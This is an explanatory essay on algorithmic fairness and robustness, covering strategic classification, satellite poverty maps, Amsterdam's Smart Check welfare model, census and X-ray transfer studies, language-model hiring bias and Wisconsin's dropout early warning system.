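Setting γ to 1 gives the utilitarian average, and setting it to 0 gives the Rawlsian rule, which considers only the worst case. With γ = 0.5 and groups of equal size, model Y scores 25% and the alternative scores 21.25%, so the developer would choose the alternative. Intermediate values of γ also answer a common criticism of Rawls, that only an extremely cautious person would plan for the worst case alone.

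Hashimoto and colleagues also draw on Rawls, but they treat accuracy as the good that society distributes. They call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, partly because the "minority" it protects is whichever set of people the model has high loss on, and these may not be the people who have suffered discrimination.

### Small changes in the input

Demographic parity can itself be described as a kind of robustness. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, ask what happens to a model's overall selection rate when the mix of groups changes. If it selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, and the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall rate is

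0.8 − 0.4π

The selection rate stays constant for every π only under demographic parity. Equal opportunity gives the same stability among people with the positive label. An agency that moves a model from one city to another might value this guarantee because it could predict how many people the model would select, but the guarantee covers only that number.

Taturyan and colleagues also connect stability under small input changes to individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. In symbols, a model h satisfies it if

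|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

where d measures how different two people are and L is a constant. Suppose h is an applicant's chance of approval and L is one percentage point per point of credit score. A mistake of 5 points in someone's credit file can then change that person's chance by at most 5 percentage points. This is useful to anyone with an error in their records, but it doesn't ensure that the original prediction was right or that a loan would help.

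For yes-or-no predictions, developers often use adversarial training. For each training example, they search for the small change δ that does the most damage, and then train the model on the altered example:

minimise over θ: average of max { loss(θ; x + δ, y) : size of δ ≤ ρ }

Decisions can be less stable for one group than for another because a decision withstands every change of size ρ only if the person is more than ρ away from the cut-off. Suppose a lender's cut-off is 600 and it wants decisions that no 10-point change can reverse. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B score within 10 points of the cut-off, 90% of A and 70% of B get such decisions. Because the objective is an average, the developer can also improve it by making decisions more stable in a large group and less stable in a small one.

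Sagawa and colleagues found a large harm of this kind with a related technique, a strong penalty on large model weights. Such a penalty isn't adversarial training, but it generally makes a model's output vary more smoothly with its input. They applied it to a model that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most of the training photographs showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so the background was a useful but unreliable clue. With ordinary training, the penalty lowered average accuracy only from 97.3% to 95.7%, but accuracy in the worst-served group fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. When they combined the same penalty with worst-group training, that group's accuracy was 84.6%. Smoothing a model therefore doesn't have to hurt a small group, but when it does, the harm can be hard to see in average accuracy.

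### Resistance to gaming

People may also change their own data to get a better decision, for example by opening extra credit lines to raise a credit score. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, studied what happens when an institution protects itself against this. In their model, the institution announces its rule, and people then change their data if a better decision is worth the expense or effort to them. The institution wants its decisions to be accurate after these changes, and it can usually make them more accurate by raising its cut-off.

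Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with an honest score of 600 or more. A loan is worth $800 to each applicant, and raising a score costs members of group A $20 a point and members of group B $40 a point. If the cut-off is 600, people in A with honest scores as low as 560 can buy their way in. If the lender raises the cut-off to 640, its decisions in group A become perfectly accurate, but qualified applicants now have to pay:

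| Honest score | Cost of reaching 600, either group | Cost of reaching 640, group A | Cost of reaching 640, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $0 | $800 | $1,600 |
| 620 | $0 | $400 | $800 |
| 640 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In group B, qualified applicants with honest scores below 620 would have to spend more than the loan is worth, so they give up and the lender refuses them.

Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted:

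social burden = E[minimum cost of acceptance | qualified]

If each group's qualified applicants are split equally among the three scores in the table, raising the cut-off increases the burden from zero to $400 in group A and to $800 in group B. Milli and colleagues proved that whenever an institution raises its cut-off to become more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming, the social burden also rises. If one group's costs are κ times the other's and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the smaller burden, so the gap grows as the cut-off rises.

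The gap in burden can also grow when raising a score is equally hard for both groups, if qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. For example, an employer may take grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness, although a careful applicant who is not a native speaker may make them too. Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, in the same US credit data that Liu and colleagues had used. A higher cut-off widened the gap in burden at every level of difficulty they tested for raising a score.

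Milli and colleagues had no data on what people spend to raise their scores, and they assumed that the spending doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. That assumption is plausible for opening unnecessary credit lines but less so for paying off debt. If the effort makes people better borrowers, a stricter cut-off might do some good, as a moderate hiring standard did in Coate and Loury's model of training. Ignoring gaming can also hurt people in need. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a disaster, which has little to spare for people who game its rules but should not make it hard for victims to qualify. They suggest a cut-off between the one that ignores gaming and the one that resists it best.

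Zuo and Khalili (2026) proved in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that, under fairly general conditions, a fixed cut-off forces nearly identical people to bear very different costs. With the cut-off at 640, a member of group A with an honest score of 600 pays $800 and gets the loan, while someone with 599 pays nothing and is refused. They propose drawing the cut-off at random from a distribution that isn't too concentrated around any one value, and they use linear programming to find the most accurate such distribution.

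If the lender draws a cut-off uniformly at random between 620 and 660, and applicants see it before they respond, the first applicant pays $300 on average and has a 50% chance of a loan. The second pays $290 on average and has a 47.5% chance. The two now get similar treatment, but the qualified applicant, who could previously have been sure of a loan, is refused half the time. Similar people can face similar costs even if those costs are high for all of them or they are often refused.

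### Poverty maps from satellite images

Poverty maps are a good test of robustness criteria because they have a clear social purpose. Household surveys are expensive and cover few places, so researchers train models to predict a neighbourhood's wealth from satellite images. Aid programmes in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used these maps to decide where to send help.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes PovertyMap, which has images of 19,669 places in 23 African countries and tests models on countries that were not in their training data. According to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), the measures are the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, and the lower of the correlations within urban and within rural areas. The second is a worst-group criterion, which matters because poverty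 is more common in rural areas, where the models did worse. In *WILDS*, the overall correlation was 0.04 lower in unseen countries than in familiar ones, but the worst-group correlation was 0.12 lower. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) still finds an overall drop, from 0.868 for new places in familiar countries to 0.830 in unseen ones.

Even a perfect correlation within every group doesn't ensure that aid reaches the poorest places first. Suppose a map overestimates every rural village's wealth by 10 points on a 100-point scale but scores every urban neighbourhood correctly. The correlation between estimated and true wealth is 1 within both rural and urban areas, so the map has a perfect worst-group result. But a village with a true score of 15 is given a 25, which makes it look richer than an urban neighbourhood with a score of 24. An agency that helps the poorest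 places first would choose the neighbourhood over the poorer village.

In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) measured how much such errors matter in ten countries, including India, Nigeria and the United States. They simulated programmes that gave aid to the 20% of areas that looked poorest in satellite images. Depending on the country, between 54% and 71% of the chosen areas were actually among the poorest 20%. The range was 38% to 73% for programmes covering only rural areas and 46% to 65% for those covering only urban areas. The images show clearly whether a place is built up, which helps to distinguish richer cities from poorer countryside but helps much less in identifying the poorest villages.

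The errors also moved aid between city and countryside. In eight countries, the rural share of aid was 1 to 5 percentage points lower than it would have been with survey data. Models tend to pull their predictions towards the average, so they overestimated the wealth of poor villages. In the Philippines and the United States, the rural share was 2 to 3 points too high. Wealth and urbanisation are less closely linked there, and the model probably missed poor people in built-up areas.

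Aiken and colleagues tried to correct the maps by shifting the urban and rural predictions to match each group's true average. This helped in many countries, but it always sent more aid to rural areas, which could make matters worse in the Philippines and the United States. In all ten countries, separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas brought each group's share of aid close to the share based on surveys. Both methods needed reliable records of which areas were urban. As with demographic parity, a programme can give each group the right share of aid and still choose the wrong places within that group.

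The pull towards the average also distorts evaluations of aid. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, found that when true wealth rose by 1 point, a typical model's prediction rose by only 0.79. A programme that raised wealth by 10 points would appear to have raised it by 7.9, so a funder might cancel it.

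One remedy is a worst-group objective with groups suited to the purpose. It divides places into fifths by wealth and penalises the model for the fifth in which its predictions are furthest off on average. This raised the figure from 0.79 to 0.99. But the model's R², the share of the variation in wealth it explained, fell from about 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.70, so a developer who compared models by R² would have rejected the one whose predictions for poor places were closer to the truth on average. The penalty helped less in a simulation where the researchers knew the true effects of aid. Estimated effects rose by 0.64 for each point of true effect, compared with 0.54 without the penalty.

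A simpler correction worked better in that simulation. If predictions equal k times true wealth plus a constant m, an analyst can estimate k and m from surveyed places, then subtract m from each prediction and divide by k. After this correction, the estimated effects rose by 1.008 points for each point of true effect. But dividing by k, which was 0.79, also makes the random error in each place's estimate about 27% larger. The correction is therefore acceptable for an average over many villages but doesn't help much in deciding which village should get aid.

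In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) address that decision. Their model had an R² of 0.75, near the top of the published range, yet it predicted that 20% of the neighbourhoods below a poverty line were above it. They therefore added a safety margin, using surveyed neighbourhoods known to be poor to calculate how far above the line a prediction must be to rule a place out. They chose the margin so that they would wrongly exclude no more than, say, 5% of poor neighbourhoods. They set a similar margin for places that look poor. With both error rates capped at 5%, the method classified 69% of neighbourhoods and left the rest undecided.

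An aid agency could then send surveyors only to the undecided neighbourhoods. In simulations for 17 countries, this delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood, on average, than sharing the money among all neighbourhoods or surveying every one. The comparison with a full survey favoured this approach, because the total budget equalled the cost of that survey, which would have left nothing for aid. Still, this criterion is much closer to the social outcome than a correlation is, because it limits the share of poor neighbourhoods that go without help.

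The cap applies to poor neighbourhoods as a whole. If a country has 1,000 poor neighbourhoods and 100 are in urban slums, a 5% cap allows 50 exclusions, and all 50 could be in the slums. Pettersson and colleagues suggest setting separate margins for such groups where there is enough survey data. The method also counts a neighbourhood just below the line the same as one where people own almost nothing. The cap holds only if the surveyed neighbourhoods resemble those where the programme will run, so Pettersson and colleagues advise agencies to pay for a small, recent survey in each new region.

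## Fairness results that do not carry over to live use

A fairness result, such as a cap on wrongly excluded neighbourhoods, may not hold beyond the data used to measure it. Developers usually measure the gap between groups on past records and then use the model on new people. Amsterdam measured these gaps with unusual care when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. In live use the model was still biased, mostly against different groups from the ones the city had worried about.

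### What Amsterdam built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators. They can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, which may delay the payment. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first check. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it did. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city projected the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save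 €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It also chose a type of model that shows how each feature affects the score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in these records. The label, "investigation-worthy", depended on staff judgement, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it in different ways. The records also covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than 50% of the records were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in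 practice.

### The city's fairness measure

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it tried to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. If p is the group's base rate, then

share wrongly flagged = FP / everyone in the group = FPR × (1 − p)

The city considered the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who did not need investigating, but thought it focused too narrowly on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

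| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data had the positive label.

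The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

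### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other cases.

Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western files and 40 of 100 Western files as worth investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 5/6 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western files as 5/4, the weighted totals are 50 and 50. Counting each of the 40 labelled Western files as 5/4 and each of the other 60 as 5/6 gives the same totals. A model trained on the weighted data should be less likely to flag files for features that are common among non-Western applicants.

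The method seemed to work in the city's tests. The new model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city published these claims in the Algorithm Register, the national register of government algorithms. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at identifying which applications to investigate. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes both claims, although it now lists the model as out of use.

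### The 2023 pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked.

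Accounts of the pilot differ on its dates. The Pulitzer Center says the city had planned to start in March 2023, the Algorithm Register gives April to July, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. More importantly, the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers relies on figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

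The city councillor responsible for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in late November 2023.

### What the cut-off explains

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for the pilot, and that the city could easily have raised it. The difference between the training data and the real applicants shows why. Suppose a model learns from data with base rate p and then meets a population with base rate q that is otherwise the same. The real odds that a person has the positive label are then

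real odds = score/(1 − score) × q/(1 − q) ÷ p/(1 − p)

If p is 50% and q is 7%, a rough guess taken from the caseworkers' figure, a score of 0.56 means only about a 9% chance that the application needs investigating. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

The cut-off doesn't clearly explain the reversed bias. Raising it would have reduced the number of people wrongly flagged in every group, but the gap between groups could have grown or shrunk, depending on who scored just above 0.56.

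The fall in the base rate doesn't explain the reversal either. Suppose that, in data like that in the table, the reweighted model had wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants in that data were in the clear, so their false positive rate, which counts only people in the clear, would have been about 1.3 times the Dutch rate. Nearly all real applicants are in the clear, so at the same rates the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

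Chance may have contributed to the 22% gap. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a gap of that size would mean it had wrongly flagged about 98 of the women. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged far more people, chance would be a less likely explanation.

The applicants of 2023 may also have differed from earlier ones, or staff may have judged the flagged cases differently. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, which hints at the second explanation because city staff decided which flags were wrong. But nobody has shown which explanation is correct, and the records make it hard to find out. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual cases, so the journalists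 sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned only totals. The city could not recreate its original division between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model did not quite match those in its bias report.

### Does closing one gap always widen another?

Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes from this that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, as long as base rates differ.

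That is not what the mathematics says. With unequal base rates, an imperfect model can't equalise all these measures at once, but every gap can still get smaller. Suppose better information had allowed the first model to wrongly flag 140 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants instead of 177, and to correctly flag 270 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants instead of 209. With everything else unchanged, the gaps would be:

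| Gap between the two groups, in percentage points | First model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 8.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 5.3 |

A city that can move its model's cut-offs but can't improve the model does face this trade-off. If Amsterdam had raised the cut-off for non-Dutch applicants alone, it would have wrongly flagged fewer of them. But their false discovery rate, which was already lower than that of Dutch applicants, would probably have fallen further, widening the gap between the two groups on that measure.

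The harm to parents was a side effect of how the city closed the gap for migrants, and no theorem makes that harm unavoidable. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, makes a similar point about fairness constraints in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's newspaper, Cursor. She says there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and they may not fit the reason for wanting equal numbers. In a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts concluded that fairness methods alone can neither demonstrate nor prevent discrimination well enough.

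### The people who objected

Amsterdam had consulted people its model would affect. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, correctly says that the council gave "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, but leaves out that the council wanted the experiment to end.

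The council's objection to Smart Check didn't depend on the results of the bias tests. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as benefits that don't keep up with the cost of living. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. The city estimated that Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

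Applicants still did not get a fair process after the pilot stopped, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the Pulitzer Center that returning to caseworkers was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. It still had good reason to stop the model, which found problems no more reliably than caseworkers and flagged more people. The model's reversed bias is a weaker reason, because the caseworkers had the same kind of bias. The pilot's main tests, for bias and for detection, did not measure whether fewer people ended up in debt.

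### Moving a model between US states

Independent audits of live public systems are rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examined five years of decisions at a public employment agency. Most evidence on whether fairness carries over therefore comes from researchers who build a model on one set of records and test it on another.

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used US census surveys from 2014 to 2018 to predict, among other things, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A standard model trained on data from the whole country gave positive predictions to white people 17.7 percentage points more often than to Black people. Using separate cut-offs for each group reduced the gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%.

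They then trained models in one state, set the cut-offs to achieve demographic parity there, and tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and the gap between groups varied widely across states, and a model could fail to meet demographic parity outside the state it was trained in. Suppose the cut-offs select 40% of each group in the first state. If Black residents of a second state have lower-paid jobs, the same cut-offs might select only 25% of them, while still selecting 40% of white residents. Taturyan and colleagues showed that demographic parity protects against a change in the mix of groups, but in this example the people within a group differ between states.

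Fairness held up much better over time. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap between groups hardly changed, with or without a fairness method. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check was different, even though the system never left the city. The census surveys sampled the population in a similar way each year, whereas Amsterdam trained its model on people it had already investigated and then used it on everyone who applied. An agency that expects fairness to last should first check that its training data represents the people the model will be used on.

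Setting the cut-offs separately in each state raised nationwide accuracy from 79.2% to 80.2% and kept the overall gap within a percentage point of zero. This requires local data on each group, which a small agency may not have.

Ding and colleagues also question the evidence on how much fairness methods reduce accuracy. Hundreds of papers have used the older Adult dataset, which also appears in the work of Hu and Chen and of Mittelstadt and colleagues. It uses the same $50,000 cutoff but describes incomes in 1994, when 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than that. A simple model is more accurate for these groups than for the population as a whole, largely because it can predict a low income for almost everyone in them. When Ding and colleagues moved the cutoff to about $25,000, achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more. A method that loses little accuracy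 on the Adult data may therefore lose much more elsewhere.

The true positive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for white people than for Black people on the reconstructed 1994 data, which has 49,531 records, and 14.8 points higher on about 1.6 million records from 2018. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because an income of $50,000 was much more common in 2018, but they give no evidence that a larger and newer dataset will close the gap by itself.

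### X-ray models at new hospitals

The same thing happens in medicine, where a lost fairness result can mean that a model misses more illness in one group. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston for four diagnostic tasks, using six training methods, including worst-group training. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness as the gap between groups in how often a model missed an illness or called a sick patient healthy.

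In Boston, models trained in the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some fairness methods closed the gap with little loss of overall performance.

The models that performed best overall in Boston also tended to perform best elsewhere, but the fairest models in Boston were not always the fairest elsewhere. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient characteristic. In five of them, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were positively but weakly correlated. In the other eight, models that were fairer in Boston were also likely to be fairer elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98 in one case. A hospital could not easily tell which of these patterns applied to it.

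The change in a gap depends on how much worse the model gets for each group:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change for group 1 − change for group 2

A model trained on X-rays from California mislabeled sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate there, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points, which nobody could have predicted from the Californian gap alone.

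Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model before moving it. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and patient characteristic, models whose internal data contained the least information about a patient's age, sex or race had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gaps on their original data. This is possibly because a model can use such characteristics as a shortcut, which may stop working in a new hospital. But choosing models this way could do harm when a characteristic has a real effect on the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

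In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) improved fairness on new data by adding AI-generated images of under-represented patients and conditions to the training data. However, the developer has to know which patients are under-represented. Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep monitoring the errors in each group and patients' health, because even a model that stays fair may not reduce health inequalities.

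### Language models and job applicants

The setting in which a large language model is used can change whenever an employer rewrites its instructions. Developers often test these models for bias with short artificial questions. One standard test gives a model a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "she" refers to. A biased model is less accurate when the correct answer goes against a stereotype.

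Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether artificial tests of bias predict bias in more realistic tasks. They gave seven models three artificial tests of gender and occupation, then had them write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. The model that was least biased on the artificial tests was also least biased in the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. Results from the realistic tasks also agreed little with each other, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might not write balanced language exercises. Seven models is a small sample, and none of the tasks affected anyone's employment, but later studies found a similar problem in hiring.

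In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide whether to offer job candidates an interview. They used real résumés, changed only the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and told the models not to discriminate. In this simple test, the gaps in interview offers between groups were close to zero.

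The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates went from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. With a description of Meta, three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps also varied with the wording of the instruction not to discriminate, and the largest was 15 points. Every clear bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

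Small changes in the instructions had effects that an employer would struggle to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations didn't help detect it. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found no mention of either in the model's reasoning.

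Since instructions were unreliable, they tried changing the models internally. They compared a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for texts about different groups, and found the direction u along which the groups differed. They then replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. This puts every candidate at the same point on the scale that separates the groups, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The gaps fell to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

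This is better evidence than a result from a single prompt, because the fix also worked in settings that the researchers had not used to build it. But the fix requires access to a model's internals, which employers using a commercial model don't usually have. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions, which real employers would normally include. *HALF* (2025) addresses this with 500 pairs of real job advertisements and anonymised résumés. However, it indicates a candidate's identity with phrases such as "Arab female software engineer", which few applicants would write about themselves.

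A newer model can also have a different bias from the one it replaces. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose white candidates for a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment had found among large US employers. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. An employer who corrected for the 2023 model's bias and kept the correction after switching to a 2024 model could have made the new model's bias worse.

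The result for GPT-5.4-mini is encouraging, but it comes from the kind of simple test that Karvonen and Marks found misleading. Gao and colleagues gave each model only the company's name, the job title, the location and the date of the advertisement, with no description of the company's culture and no limit on how many candidates to accept. They also turned off the model's reasoning. An employer using the same model with longer instructions would need to test it again.

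Changing the names on identical résumés can't show whether a model chooses good candidates, because a model that picked people at random would pass this test. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) therefore constructs cases in which the better candidate is known, so an auditor can check both whether a model treats groups equally and whether it recommends the better candidate.

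## Why an accurate and fair score may not help anyone

A model can stay accurate and fair in live use without changing anyone's outcome. Predicting that a student will drop out helps keep the student in school only if someone acts on the prediction and what they do works. Wisconsin has been sending its schools these predictions for more than a decade, and researchers have used its records to check whether more students graduated as a result.

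### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to raise graduation rates and narrow the large gap between Black and white students. DEWS estimates each student's chance of graduating on time from more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income, race and school size. It then labels the student as high, moderate or low risk. The department advises schools to help high-risk students first but doesn't require them to.

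Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied records from 2013 to 2021. They concentrated on the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders, which school counsellors use when students start high school:

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
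| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% |

The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating on time, but ranked students in roughly the right order. If you picked one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, the first would have the better score about 80% of the time.

### Whether the labels raised graduation

Comparing the rows of that table can't show whether a high-risk label helps, because high-risk students would graduate less often anyway. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. DEWS adds a margin of error, usually about 3 percentage points, to a student's estimated chance of graduating. If the result, u, is below 78.5%, the student gets the high-risk label. Students at 78.4% and 78.6% are almost identical, but only the first gets the label. The effect to be measured is

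effect = E[graduation if labelled high − graduation if labelled moderate | u = 78.5%]

The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They used data on the 1,888 students within one percentage point of the cut-off, all from districts that logged in to see the scores at least once a year.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to +11.6). A moderate-risk label, compared with a low-risk one, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to +7.1). The labels may therefore have helped a lot, done nothing or done slight harm.

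Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so roughly 7,150 per grade get a high-risk label. If the effect were 4.8 points for all of them, about 343 more students in each grade would graduate. The ends of the interval correspond to 143 fewer graduates and 829 more. But the study measured the effect only near the cut-off, and it could be larger or smaller for students at much higher risk. The estimate may also overstate the total benefit. If a counsellor spends an hour with a high-risk student instead of a moderate-risk one, the comparison counts the moderate-risk student's loss as part of the benefit, along with the high-risk student's gain.

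The study couldn't rule out a substantial effect, so *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* goes too far in describing it as finding none. The Markup, the news organisation that published the article, had seen the results early. Evidence from elsewhere is not encouraging, though. Perdomo and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in 73 schools, about half of which were randomly assigned an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but suspensions and low grades were no different.

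One possible explanation is that schools had too little guidance and money to help the students who were labeled. Sara Croney, a school superintendent, told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

### False alarms and race

The Markup found that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time, and wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white ones. Perdomo and colleagues found a bias that seems to go the other way. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores around 35% and non-white students closer to 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach the white students first, although both groups needed help equally.

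Both findings can be true if The Markup's error rate is the false positive rate, which here is the share of graduates whom DEWS had wrongly labelled. By The Markup's figures, 71% of Black students graduate on time, compared with 94% of white students. With this gap, DEWS's labels can be right more often for Black students even if their false positive rate is higher, the same pattern as in Amsterdam's first model.

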